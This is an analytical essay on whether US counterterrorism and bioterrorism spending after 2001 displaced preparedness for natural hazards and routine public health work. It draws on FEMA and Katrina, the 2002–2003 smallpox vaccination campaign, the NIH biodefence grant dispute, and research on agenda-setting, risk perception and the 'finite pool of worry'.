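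The attacks are also a poor marker for when terrorism gained priority at FEMA. On 8 May 2001, President Bush ordered the creation of FEMA's Office of National Preparedness to coordinate federal programmes for dealing with the consequences of weapons of mass destruction. The next month, Allbaugh reorganised the agency to make room for it. Some of the decline that Birkland places before the attacks may therefore reflect a shift towards terrorism that was already under way.

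Critics who compared FEMA in 2005 with FEMA in 2000 exaggerated the fall, because they were comparing it with its best period. In *The Red Pill*, an essay the Social Science Research Council published a few weeks after Katrina, Tierney called James Lee Witt's years at FEMA "an anomaly" and thought the agency had merely returned to business as usual under Allbaugh. FEMA's earlier history supports her. Within four years of Ronald Reagan's election, Kramer wrote, its budget for security programmes was 12 times its budget for natural disasters.

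According to Birkland, the 2001 attacks made firefighters, police and medical crews the public face of emergency work, and policymakers concentrated on response. The Homeland Security Act then moved FEMA's preparedness functions elsewhere in DHS. Drawing on a 2006 review by the department's inspector general, Birkland says attention to natural hazards and mitigation fell as a result, though perhaps unintentionally.

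### Did other policy areas resist?

FEMA's experience might not be typical. In *Widespread Policy Disruption*, May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009) looked beyond emergency management and traced how the threat of terrorism affected a range of policy areas dealing with public risks over 25 years. In each area, they measured how much attention policymakers gave to terrorism and how volatile policymaking became. They treated each area as a policy subsystem, the settled community of officials, legislators and interest groups that handles one subject.

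The disruption was selective, whereas a vivid threat that displaced everything around it should have disrupted most of these areas. Terrorism captured policymakers' attention in several areas, but policymaking did not increase in all of them. Creating DHS also changed federal agencies' involvement less than the department's size would suggest. May and colleagues concluded that established policy communities buffered their subjects against the shock.

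That finding counts against a general law that new threats push old ones aside. It is weaker evidence about floods and storms, because a policy area can keep its laws and congressional committees while its offices lose staff or its grants lose value, and measures of attention and policymaking would miss those losses. The finding also fits what happened to FEMA, if stronger communities have stronger buffers. Birkland observes that the FBI and CIA stayed out of DHS, while FEMA was politically weaker and less able to rally its supporters against the merger.

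### Katrina as evidence

After Hurricane Katrina made landfall on 29 August 2005, the levees around New Orleans failed and water covered most of the city. Critics soon blamed the slow federal response on the attention given to terrorism. Nextgov thought the slow response might have been predictable from GAO's interviews with first responders. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the causal claim most plainly in *Using Organizations*. He argued that FEMA had focused on natural disasters under Clinton, and that its capacity for disaster relief decayed after the Bush administration turned it towards terrorism. Tierney agreed, attributing the devastation less to nature than to long-term trends and, above all, to the politics that followed 11 September.

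FEMA was weaker by 2005. Tierney reported that many experienced people left after the attacks and more left after the merger. Marty Bahamonde, the FEMA official sent to New Orleans ahead of the storm, recalled in WNYC Studios' *American Emergency* that the workforce had dwindled by almost half, though his figure is from memory and not from a staffing record. The Los Angeles Times' *Why FEMA Was Missing in Action* (2005) reported a smaller but more specific loss: FEMA had once had red, white and blue teams and now had only red and white.

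According to Birkland, the White House argued in its own review that Katrina might have overwhelmed any government, including the better FEMA of the Clinton years. Some defenders of the administration blamed Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, for requesting an emergency declaration instead of the stronger disaster declaration. But Birkland points out that she wrote to the president on 27 August, two days before landfall, asking for a disaster declaration. The case against the city is stronger. Mayor Ray Nagin and his staff did not carry out their emergency plan, and New Orleans had far less capacity than the storm required.

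Weak appointees could also explain much of the failure. Allbaugh had been Bush's campaign manager, and Brown, Allbaugh's college friend, had previously worked for the International Arabian Horse Association. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, nine years before the attacks, and a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration then found that the agency was badly managed and had too many political appointees. FEMA could therefore fail without a wave of terrorism money. Security spending may still have contributed to that earlier failure, however, since FEMA had spent much of the 1980s preparing for nuclear war.

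Two other causes had little to do with preparedness grants. The Iraq war took many of the people and much of the equipment that states relied on in a storm. By April 2004 Louisiana had 59% of its National Guard alerted, mobilised or deployed, the third-highest rate in the country, and a Mississippi engineering battalion trained to repair hurricane damage had come home without its equipment. A major project to strengthen the New Orleans levees also almost stopped in 2004 for lack of money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue* (2005). The Army Corps of Engineers, which is outside DHS, was responsible for the levees, so a larger FEMA grant would not have finished them.

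Katrina therefore shows that FEMA couldn't cope with a very large storm in 2005, but the failure had too many causes for this one disaster to show how much the focus on terrorism contributed. The best evidence concerns the reorganisation, not the grants. Ridge had asked the RAND Corporation, better known for military research, to develop the new National Response Plan, although FEMA had already begun developing ideas for it. The plan was only months old when the storm hit, and Chertoff did not order its use until two days after landfall. In June 2005, Brown had warned DHS's deputy secretary that taking preparedness away from FEMA would "destroy the emergency management cycle and lead to failure". He had an interest in keeping those functions, but he wrote before the storm, so the warning wasn't hindsight.

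Birkland says his argument does not depend on Katrina. That is sensible, because the ordinary work of emergency offices provides better evidence of displacement than the week of Katrina does.

### What the two kinds of preparedness could share

The best objection to the claim that terrorism money took from natural hazards is GAO's finding that 30 of DHS's 36 target capabilities served all hazards. GAO based this on DHS's definition of each capability, and DHS officials agreed. The 30 included all 21 response capabilities, among them evacuation, shelter, search and rescue, and emergency medical care. People in New Orleans needed all four, so terrorism money spent on them also helped prepare for hurricanes.

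First responders mostly agreed with GAO. Of the 51 departments that answered a question about recovery, 31 said recovering from an attack was similar to recovering from a disaster. State and local officials also preferred equipment they could use every day, partly to stop it "rotting on the shelf".

If terrorism grants were building capabilities that a hurricane also requires, $11.3 billion over four years should have helped with Katrina. Critics can't explain why it didn't just by saying that the money went to terrorism, and defenders have to explain where the shared capabilities were. GAO couldn't settle the matter because there were no performance standards for first responders.

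The figure of 30 also overstates the overlap, for two reasons. First, GAO counted a capability as shared if it was useful in any emergency besides terrorism, whether or not it would help in a flood. Bomb disposal qualified because police deal with ordinary bombs, and decontamination qualified because fire crews deal with chemical spills. Second, the figure does not measure spending. A county could spend most of its grant on chemical weapons detectors, and GAO's list would still show 30 shared capabilities and six for terrorism.

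Mitigation was the hardest work to share between terrorism and natural hazards. GAO noted that the capability of protecting critical infrastructure included traditional mitigation, such as rewriting building codes and fastening shelves to walls, but DHS had defined it solely in terms of attacks. A town could get some earthquake or storm protection from work under that heading, but little help with flood buyouts.

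Grants that pay for equipment but not wages can also take staff hours from a flood programme, even when its own budget is untouched. In early 2005 the chief emergency manager of a large southern city told Tierney that "we just fill out forms and manage DHS grants". He wanted accountants so that his staff could go back to emergency management. Tierney blamed the design of the grants, which offered plenty of money for equipment but little for people to run the programmes. This is one city's account, but GAO's interviews suggest similar problems elsewhere, with 48 of the 69 departments reporting problems paying for staff, maintenance, equipment or training, or securing money over several years.

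Exercises fall in between. Daryl Lee Spiewak, president of the International Association of Emergency Managers, needed a grant for flood training, so his department simulated a terrorist attack on a dam, which let his staff practise for a flood. This works when the two emergencies look alike to responders on the ground, and it helps only the place where the exercise happens.

Hurricane Pam was the exercise that mattered most for New Orleans. Over eight days in July 2004, 250 officials from more than 50 agencies worked through an imaginary Category 3 hurricane that flooded the city and damaged 80% of its buildings. They drew up plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, but everyone involved knew they needed further sessions to finish the work, and budget shortfalls delayed those. In April 2005, while the planners were still looking for money, DHS ran TOPOFF3, the largest terrorism drill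 in US history, at a cost of $16 million. Hospitals in New Jersey practised treating thousands of mock patients, and hospitals in a hurricane zone could have learned from that. But Louisiana officials could not learn from the drill how to move people out of New Orleans. When the 2005 hurricane season began, the planners had finished less than 10% of the transport plan for buses and the people who would need them.

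## What did bioterrorism money do to ordinary public health and microbiology?

Like the emergency managers, local health officials and microbiologists complained that counterterrorism money was hurting everyday work. Their complaint is easier to test because health departments answered surveys about the services they were struggling to maintain, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, published yearly counts of its grants.

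In autumn 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, and 11 people fell ill from inhaling them, five of whom died. After the attacks, the bioterrorism budget of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rose from $305 million in fiscal 2001 to $2.98 billion in fiscal 2002, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005). The money paid for research, a national drug stockpile and local preparedness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, offered $918 million in grants to 62 state, territorial and local health agencies in 2002. The grants then shrank slightly each year, to $849 million in 2004. A separate programme for hospitals was worth about $125 million in 2002 and, according to the Trust for America's Health, $498 million in 2003.

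These grants had a wider purpose than the one the PATRIOT Act set for first-responder grants. GAO later described the goal of both health programmes as preparing for bioterrorism and "other large-scale public health emergencies", including natural outbreaks. The CDC money went to planning, disease surveillance, laboratories, communications, public information and training, all of which a health department would also need in a flu epidemic.

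But tuberculosis clinics and home visits to pregnant women are not part of the response to a large-scale emergency. In *Progress and Peril*, a study for the Century Foundation think tank, Gursky (2003) explains that Congress has often given health money in "categorical" grants, each tied to one disease or group of people. Such grants attract supporters who lobby to keep them. Block grants, which states can spend on any health need, have no natural supporters and are easier to cut. A health department could therefore have a well-funded laboratory and a struggling clinic.

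### What health departments reported

As the money arrived, the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) surveyed the local health departments it represents. According to Scherr's news report *Terror Fears Bring New Health Funding*, 53% of the agencies that responded said bioterrorism preparedness had made it difficult to maintain routine services, and 37% said the new funding had also helped their other programmes. A department could have experienced both effects, for example by losing nurses' time and gaining a better laboratory in the same year.

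Scherr does not give the number of agencies in the survey, which was probably the one described in a 2003 newsletter article, *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts*. About half the respondents in that survey reported losses to other health programmes, and a third reported gains. In the same survey, 539 agencies answered a question about smallpox. Gursky counts nearly 3,050 public health agencies in the country, so NACCHO heard from fewer than one in five. Agencies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

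An agency that finds it "difficult" to maintain a service may still be maintaining it. The Advocate (2003) nevertheless reported that about half of the 539 departments had cut established services to pay for smallpox vaccinations. NACCHO's own account was more careful: about half said that preparedness planning had "taken away from" other work, and an unspecified but significant number had deferred, delayed or cancelled particular programmes. NACCHO also pointed out that the disruption began before anyone had been vaccinated, so planning alone had caused it.

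The most common complaint in the survey, made by 79% of the 539 agencies, was that preparing for smallpox had harmed their other bioterrorism work, such as disease surveillance and plans for anthrax, ricin or a radioactive bomb. NACCHO's director, Patrick Libbey, had told a Senate subcommittee something similar. Infection Control Today's *NACCHO Official Says Unfunded Smallpox Vaccination Program Hurts Readiness* reports his figure from another survey, in which more than 58% of 718 respondents said smallpox was hurting the rest of their bioterrorism effort. The agencies had received money to prepare for a range of biological attacks, but much of their work had gone into smallpox.

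Libbey was asking Congress for more money that would have gone to his members, so an outside check is useful. In *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?*, Staiti, Katz and Hoadley (2003) reported on visits to 12 communities that the Center for Studying Health System Change, a research group, regarded as nationally representative. They found that health departments had become more visible and credible, had stronger infrastructure and worked better with other services. The harm was modest, mainly staff diversions and delays to some programmes. But as the visits went on from autumn 2002 into 2003, people in these communities worried increasingly that smallpox vaccination was taking resources from routine immunisation, screening and health promotion.

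These findings are compatible with NACCHO's, because many health departments could each have lost a small amount of routine work. In McLean County, Illinois, the health director told Scherr that his staff spent about 40 hours a month on terrorism preparedness, time they would otherwise have spent tracking tuberculosis and preventing sexually transmitted diseases. That is about a quarter of one full-time job. A director could truthfully report such a loss to NACCHO as harm to routine work, even if a visiting researcher could reasonably call it modest.

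Onondaga County, New York, had a much larger loss. It received $458,000 for bioterrorism and spent $485,635 more than that, so it paid over half the cost itself. Its health commissioner, Lloyd Novick, said tuberculosis work, cancer programmes and home visits to women with high-risk pregnancies had gone short as a result. A grant that didn't cover the work it required could therefore leave a county with less money for other services. San Antonio's health director estimated that federal money had covered about 80% of his district's costs, and said some other efforts had been "displaced for a while".

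Berkeley, California, had the opposite experience, according to its health director, Poki Namkung. She spent about 80% of her time rebuilding the city's public health system with the federal money and told Scherr, "We haven't cut back on anything." One of the city's volunteer health commissioners disagreed and worried that staff were spending less time on low-income minority communities. In nearby Contra Costa County, officials used communications bought for bioterrorism to warn parents quickly, in English and Spanish, about a tuberculosis case at a high school. The money clearly helped with frequent hazards, though mostly in communications and laboratories, and the losses were in work that nurses and clinic staff did in person.

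Falling state budgets are a rival explanation for some of those losses. *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (Markowitz and Rosner 2004), a history based largely on interviews with state officials, found that recessions had begun in some states before the 2001 attacks and forced cuts in health spending. According to Gursky, state and local governments paid for about 70% of public health services in 2000, so a cut there could easily outweigh a federal grant. But Markowitz and Rosner also conclude that the federal smallpox campaign made the states' budget problems worse.

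### The smallpox campaign

The smallpox campaign is the best evidence that bioterrorism work displaced other work in local health departments, because CDC told them to move money to it from other programs. The United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination by 1972, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. After the anthrax letters, officials feared that a hostile government or terrorists might have the virus.

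The campaign began as a much smaller proposal. In June 2002 CDC's expert advisers on vaccines recommended vaccinating only the people who would deal with the first cases, and their chairman, John Modlin, put the number at up to 20,000. In July the New York Times reported that the government planned to vaccinate half a million people. The advisers endorsed about that number in October. They explained that patients would go to the nearest emergency department rather than a designated smallpox hospital, so each of the country's 5,100 or so acute-care hospitals would need a team of about 100. One adviser, Paul Offit, dissented, saying there was a sense that "the course was already set".

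President Bush announced the smallpox vaccination policy on 13 December 2002 and said the government had no information that an attack was imminent. The first phase was to vaccinate about 500,000 volunteer health workers within 30 days. The second would extend to as many as 10 million health workers, police officers, firefighters and others. Members of the public who insisted could have a newer vaccine later.

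The smallpox vaccination campaign had no money of its own at first. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) records that on 22 November 2002 CDC told the 62 agencies to carry it out by redirecting the bioterrorism grants they already had. They had until 9 December to submit plans. CDC thought vaccination would cost $10 to $15 a person, since it supplied the vaccine and needles free. Local officials, who had to train staff, run clinics and follow up patients, estimated $100 to $400.

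Health departments staffed the smallpox vaccination campaign by interrupting other work. California Healthline's *New York Times Examines Impact of Smallpox Vaccination Plan on Public Health* (2003) reported that some curtailed children's dental examinations and tuberculosis screening. In March, KFF Health News' *State, Local Health Officials Cut Budgets of HIV/AIDS, Prenatal Care Programs* (2003) summarised reports of cuts to HIV/AIDS and prenatal care. Karen Nikolai, who supervised immunisation in Hennepin County, Minnesota, told Scherr that she and several colleagues "had to drop much of our regular work". She still thought the campaign partly worthwhile because it improved the county's readiness for a real emergency.

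Seattle had a syphilis epidemic among gay and bisexual men at the time. Alonzo Plough, director of public health for Seattle and King County, told The Advocate that his department would have responded faster and more effectively if he could have put enough infectious-disease staff on syphilis instead of smallpox. This is the most direct evidence of displacement in this case because it identifies staff who were needed for syphilis but were working on smallpox. It is still one director's judgement, and nobody measured how many infections a faster response would have prevented.

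The campaign vaccinated far fewer people than planned. Four doctors in Connecticut received the vaccine on the first day, 24 January 2003. By 4 April the total was 31,297, about 6% of the target. It reached 38,004 in late July and 39,579 a year later. Only about 25 people had been vaccinated in the three months before that last count.

Health officials and reporters often blamed the drop in volunteers on heart problems that came to light in March. Three people, two of them civilians, died of heart attacks within weeks of vaccination. Later research found no more heart attacks than one would expect in a group that size, but it also became clear that the vaccine could cause inflammation of the heart, a complication that surprised doctors. Before this news, between 3,000 and 5,000 people a week were volunteering. The rate fell below 1,500 and then, by the end of April, to a few hundred.

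The smallpox vaccination campaign was failing before anyone died. Even at 5,000 vaccinations a week, reaching 500,000 would have taken nearly two years. Many hospitals feared that newly vaccinated staff would infect patients with weak immune systems, and the HHS secretary, Tommy Thompson, estimated that a third of hospitals would not take part. Volunteers had no guarantee of compensation for injury until Bush signed a law on 30 April. The Institute of Medicine also faulted the government for hurrying while insisting that no attack was imminent. Many health workers suspected the campaign was connected to the approaching war in Iraq, and their motivation seems to have fallen further as the fighting wound down without any release of smallpox.

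The armed forces ran a parallel programme that had vaccinated more than 631,000 people by August 2004. They could order designated personnel to accept the vaccine, whereas the civilian campaign needed the consent of hospitals and volunteers. The civilian campaign could therefore take nurses away from their usual work and still vaccinate few health workers.

The financial cost was small compared with the grants. State agencies later put their average cost at $265 per vaccination, and local agencies put theirs at $204. If the two costs don't overlap, 39,579 vaccinations cost about $19 million, or 2% of the $918 million that CDC had offered in 2002. HHS added $100 million for smallpox in May 2003. That would have paid the local cost of nearly all 500,000 vaccinations, but by then hardly anyone was volunteering. One local official told a House committee that the money came too late for her agency,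 which had already "cut other commitments".

The bill was modest but there were many complaints, which suggests that the shortage was of staff, as it was in emergency management. In Hennepin County, for example, the people who ran the immunisation service also did the smallpox work. The cost estimates may also have missed some of the time managers spent on planning.

The campaign had some benefits for natural disease. Monkeypox, a related virus that can look like smallpox, broke out in the Midwest in May and June 2003 after people caught it from pet prairie dogs, and CDC received reports of 71 cases in six states. Doctors had recently learned to recognise such diseases, and trained vaccinators gave 30 people the smallpox vaccine to protect them. Local experts still took 13 days to alert CDC. CIDRAP's *Survey suggests half of states could give smallpox shots to all* describes a survey of state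 health officials in which about half the states appeared able to vaccinate their whole populations, an ability that would help in other epidemics too. These gains went to emergency response and did nothing for the dental or prenatal services that had lost resources to the campaign.

### The microbiologists' letter

Among researchers, the dispute was about which microbes scientists studied. On 4 March 2005, *Science* published *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005), addressed to the director of NIH. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter, and 758 microbiologists signed it. According to *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (The Daily Princetonian, 2005), all of them had served on two of NIH's groups for reviewing microbiology grants or had received grants through them.

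They objected to a decision in 2001 and 2002 by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most work on infection, to give priority to biodefence. They called the result a "misdirection of NIH priorities" and a crisis for microbiology. They compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with grants awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the priority bioweapon agents, such as anthrax and plague, rose about fifteenfold, from 33 to 497. Grants on model microbes with no connection to biodefence fell 41%, and grants on other disease-causing microbes fell 27%. Model microbes are the well-understood bacteria and yeasts that biologists use to study how cells work.

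UCSF (2005), reporting on a signatory at the university, gave tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia as examples of the research that was losing out. Ebright, another signatory, told Miller in *Scientists*, a news report in *The Scientist*, that the imbalance made the next breakthroughs in microbiology more likely to happen outside the United States. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that 77 NIH scientists had joined the criticism and that Zerhouni had agreed to meet the organisers.

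NIAID published a long reply, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), on 17 March. It mainly argued that the administration had already decided to spend the money on biodefence research, and that the only open question was whether NIH, the Defense Department or DHS would receive it. Without biodefence, NIAID said, NIH's budget would have been $1.5 billion lower in fiscal 2003 and lower by similar amounts in later years. It added that another agency might not have given the money to university microbiologists.

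It also criticised the letter's method on three grounds:

- The organisers had counted grants from only four of NIH's review panels, while between 21 and 30 panels were reviewing work on bacterial physiology for NIAID.
- They had searched a public database for the names of diseases. An abstract can mention plague without the project studying the plague bacterium.
- They had compared a period of five years with one of four years and four months.

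The table shows the effect of the last error by converting the letter's totals to a yearly rate. This assumes that NIAID spread its awards evenly through each year.

| Grants on | 1996–2000, total | 2001–January 2005, total | Change in total | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapon agents | 33 | 497 | about 15 times | about 17 times |
| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
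| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

The correction removes about a quarter of the fall in grants on model microbes and two-fifths of the fall for other pathogens. Even if NIAID had awarded nothing in the last four months, the yearly rate for model microbes would still have dropped by about 26%. The correction can't account for the choice of panels, however. If applicants had moved to panels that the organisers left out, the letter would show a decline even though only the reviewers had changed.

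### Which side the figures support

*Biodefense spending by the numbers* (Miller 2005), in *The Scientist*, compared the two sides' data and concluded that they gave "certainly not a clear picture". The picture is clearer if money and subjects are considered separately. NIAID's figures, which cover the whole institute, settle most of the question about money.

| Fiscal year | Other research, budget | Biodefence, budget | Other research, grants | Biodefence, grants |
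|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $1,744 million | $33 million | 3,168 | 82 |
| 2002 | $2,153 million | $187 million | 3,398 | 190 |
| 2003 | $2,445 million | $1,162 million | 3,478 | 491 |
| 2004 | $2,542 million | $1,600 million | 3,376 | 741 |
| 2005 | $2,646 million | $1,658 million | 3,280 (estimate) | 887 (estimate) |

The biodefence money was largely new. Between 2000 and 2005, NIAID's budget for research other than biodefence grew by 52%, while the equivalent budget for the whole of NIH, most of which had little to do with infection, grew by 50%. If biodefence had been taking money from NIAID's other work, that work should have fallen behind the rest of NIH. NIAID did slightly overstate the increase. Biodefence received about $1.53 billion in 2003, including $371 million for buildings that the table leaves out, but it had already received $187 million in 2002, so the increase was about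 $1.35 billion.

The number of non-biodefence grants fell by 198, or about 6%, between 2003 and 2005. NIAID blamed rising costs per grant and a nearly flat budget. Its figures support this, since spending on these grants rose by 9% over the two years while the average grant rose from about $426,000 to $495,000. Biodefence may still have taken a small amount of money from other research. Its funding, including money for buildings, was about $125 million higher in 2005 than in 2003. At $495,000 each, that would have paid for some 250 other grants, more than the number lost. But the increase displaced those grants only if Congress would have let NIAID spend the money on something else, and NIAID's account suggests it would not have.

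The letter makes a stronger case about which subjects received funding. NIAID's "other research" includes HIV, asthma, immunology and malaria, so a healthy total can hide a decline in the basic study of bacteria. NIAID listed large increases for particular diseases between 2000 and 2004, including 105% for tuberculosis and 270% for salmonella. Those figures counter the claim that important diseases had lost out, especially as biodefence money paid for part of the work on three diseases that the letter listed as important to public health. But every item on NIAID's list is a disease or a microbe that causes one, not a model organism that scientists study for its own sake.

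NIAID said that grants for bacterial physiology had risen significantly once the biodefence money arrived. Its total covers all the review panels, unlike the letter's count, but doesn't separate work on anthrax or plague from work on harmless laboratory strains. A scientist who studied how bacteria build their cell walls could apply with a priority pathogen instead of a model organism, and the total would go up while work on the model organism went down. NIAID considered this a benefit because many processes are common to both kinds of bacteria. The signatories could reply that model organisms are useful because many laboratories have studied them for a long time, and that they are safer and easier to work with than the plague bacterium.

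The way NIH chose grants also affected which subjects scientists studied. Scientists' own proposals on any topic went to the same review panels and competed on merit, so NIAID had some reason to reject the letter's proposal to merge the panels. But NIAID also invited applications on biodefence topics, sent them to special panels and paid for them from a reserved fund. Although NIAID stressed that this fund did not compete with other research for money, it did compete for scientists, because laboratories could see that biodefence had money set aside.

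NIAID's published success rates imply that by 2004 about a quarter of applications for its main types of grant were for biodefence. Applicants succeeded 25.9% of the time in biodefence and 23.5% of the time in other fields. These similar rates suggest that many researchers had moved into biodefence or had rewritten proposals to qualify for its funding. If the new money had gone to the same few anthrax specialists, they should have had far better odds than everyone else. NIAID considered such movement normal and cited influenza researchers who took up SARS, a new respiratory disease, without harming influenza research. That may be true of a short outbreak, but biodefence funding lasted for years, and a laboratory that took up plague had less time for *E. coli* even when NIH had money for both.

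## Why do vivid and new threats draw more than frequent ones?

After 2001, emergency offices, health departments and laboratories gave more time to kinds of attack that few Americans had experienced. Spending rules kept them focused on these threats, but Congress wrote the first of those rules within weeks of the 2001 attacks, and it had done nothing on that scale after the floods and hurricanes of the 1990s. Political scientists explain such choices by how governments pick the few problems they can deal with at once, and psychologists explain them by how people judge danger.

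### How an event reaches the top of the agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when officials recognise a problem, a solution is ready and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. He called this a policy window. He thought a disaster could open one but rarely did so alone, and more often strengthened a concern that people already had. The 2001 attacks fit his account, because officials had worried about terrorism for years and Congress already had a grant programme for cities that it could enlarge.

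Birkland applies the idea to disasters and describes changes in disaster policy as often event-driven. He also shows that these changes can be a poor match for the failures in the event. Emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon performed well on 11 September, and New York's officials moved their emergency operations centre twice under extreme pressure. The failures he lists were in intelligence, military planning and immigration control, but Congress reorganised emergency management. Just over three years after Katrina, Birkland judged that the opportunity for major reform had passed because the economic crisis and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan filled the national agenda.

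Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) why such changes are so abrupt. Hundreds of committees and agencies can work on separate subjects at once, but the president and congressional leaders can handle only a few. Most subjects therefore stay with specialists, who adjust last year's budget slightly. When a subject reaches the leaders, they may make up for years of neglect in one step. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in federal budgets, where most yearly changes were tiny but very large jumps were much more common than a bell curve would predict.

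This puts frequent hazards at a disadvantage because specialists usually cope with them. When a county handles its spring flood competently, nobody in Washington has a reason to think about floods. But while the theory explains why budgets jump, it does little to predict which threat will make them jump, and a hurricane can also reach the top of the agenda.

Large natural disasters got intense coverage in US news for a while, but ordinary environmental hazards got very little between them. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, collected 271,854 articles about risk that 17 national US outlets published between 2000 and July 2021. They sorted the articles by topic with a statistical model and looked for events that produced abnormally heavy coverage on at least two days within a month. Of the fourteen events that qualified, three were environmental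 (Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2017 hurricane season), as many as in geopolitics. Yet only 6% of all risk news was about the environment, compared with 13% about geopolitics.

### Why some dangers seem larger than others

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. They called this the availability heuristic. It works well when common things are easy to remember, but badly when news coverage makes rare things memorable. In a 1978 study led by Sarah Lichtenstein, people judged that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma did, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

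Availability can favour floods over terrorism, since people whose street flooded last spring recall floods very easily. This could help explain why Washington and the towns disagreed after 2001. Federal officials and townspeople had all seen the towers fall, but the fire chief in a river town had also spent years pumping out basements.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named a different error in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003). When a possible outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and almost ignore how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) showed this effect in an experiment that asked some people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and others what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock.

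| Imagined outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A 99-fold rise in probability raised the payment 18-fold for the cash but by less than half for the shock. An official who thinks about bombs the way these people thought about shocks will compare a nuclear attack with a flood by their worst cases, and will always rank the flood lower. However, the payments were hypothetical, and an agency with actuaries and auditors should do better than a volunteer answering a questionnaire.

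Neither error explains why people dread some causes of death more than others that kill as many. Paul Slovic worked on that problem by asking people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities and then looking for qualities that went together. In *Perception of Risk* (1987) he reported two main dimensions:

- Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, fatal, unfair in whom it harms and capable of killing many people at once.
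- Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science.

Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and bicycles scored low on both. Lay people's judgements of risk closely followed dread, while experts' judgements mostly followed the number of deaths a year.

*Credible Threat* (Bostrom and colleagues, 2020) tested similar dimensions on Covid-19 and climate change. Dread and perceived threat formed one dimension, and a second combined how informed people felt with how well they thought science understood the risk. People who saw more threat were more willing to have the government pay for research to reduce it, even after controlling for political orientation and how well people thought the risk was understood. This correlation doesn't show that frightening people would raise budgets, but it connects dread with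 spending more directly than most of this research does.

In an exchange published by Cato Unbound (2009), the risk researcher William Burns added that terrorism is intentional and that nobody can declare the danger over after an attack. Burns and Slovic simulated how fear would spread through a community and predicted that it would rise more after an attack than after an accident or natural disaster, and then fall slowly. Polls that Burns cites are consistent with a slow decline. In 2001 almost half of Americans strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if it intruded on some people's rights, and in 2003 about 30% still did.

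Politicians also have reasons to keep people afraid. In the same exchange, the political scientist John Mueller observed that people forget a warning of an attack that never comes but remember a reassurance that proves wrong. Officials worried about their reputations will therefore warn too often. Bernard Finel, another contributor, accused the Bush administration of deliberately exploiting the fear, but he also thought it a mistake to understate a threat he expected to last a generation.

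### Does worry run out?

A vivid threat could gain money without reducing concern about other hazards, but frequent hazards would lose more attention if worrying about one threat left people less able to worry about others. The psychologist Elke Weber called this idea the "finite pool of worry". Earlier evidence for it came from events such as the 2008 recession, when doubts about climate change grew, but a recession changes many things besides worry.

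Covid-19 offered a better test, because it arrived suddenly and had no obvious connection with climate policy. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19, although much of the country was still under restrictions.

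Evensen's team also examined about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of them in the year before March 2020 and in 0.064% over the following months, a fall of more than half. People still considered climate change serious but were evidently discussing it much less.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 and worry about it rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. An earlier presentation of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), describes daily data from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, including about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It also reports that more Covid-19 cases were associated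 with less attention to terrorism but more worry about it. A catastrophic threat can thus lose attention to a newer one, just as a frequent hazard can.

In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,998 people in Norway in January 2020 and again a year later. Worry about climate change had fallen a little, mainly among people born before 1980, which seems to fit Weber's idea. But among the 2,065 who also answered questions about the virus, those who worried more about infection had not lost more of their worry about climate change, so something else may have caused the fall. However, few of these respondents worried much about infection, so the survey was a weak test of what intense fear would do.

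The strongest support for a finite pool of worry comes from Twitter. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that when Covid-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets contained less fear and anger. This happened even though Twitter had more daily users and wildfires were burning more land in the United States. The study covered nearly 19 million tweets, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), controlled for media coverage, disasters and the 2020 election. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

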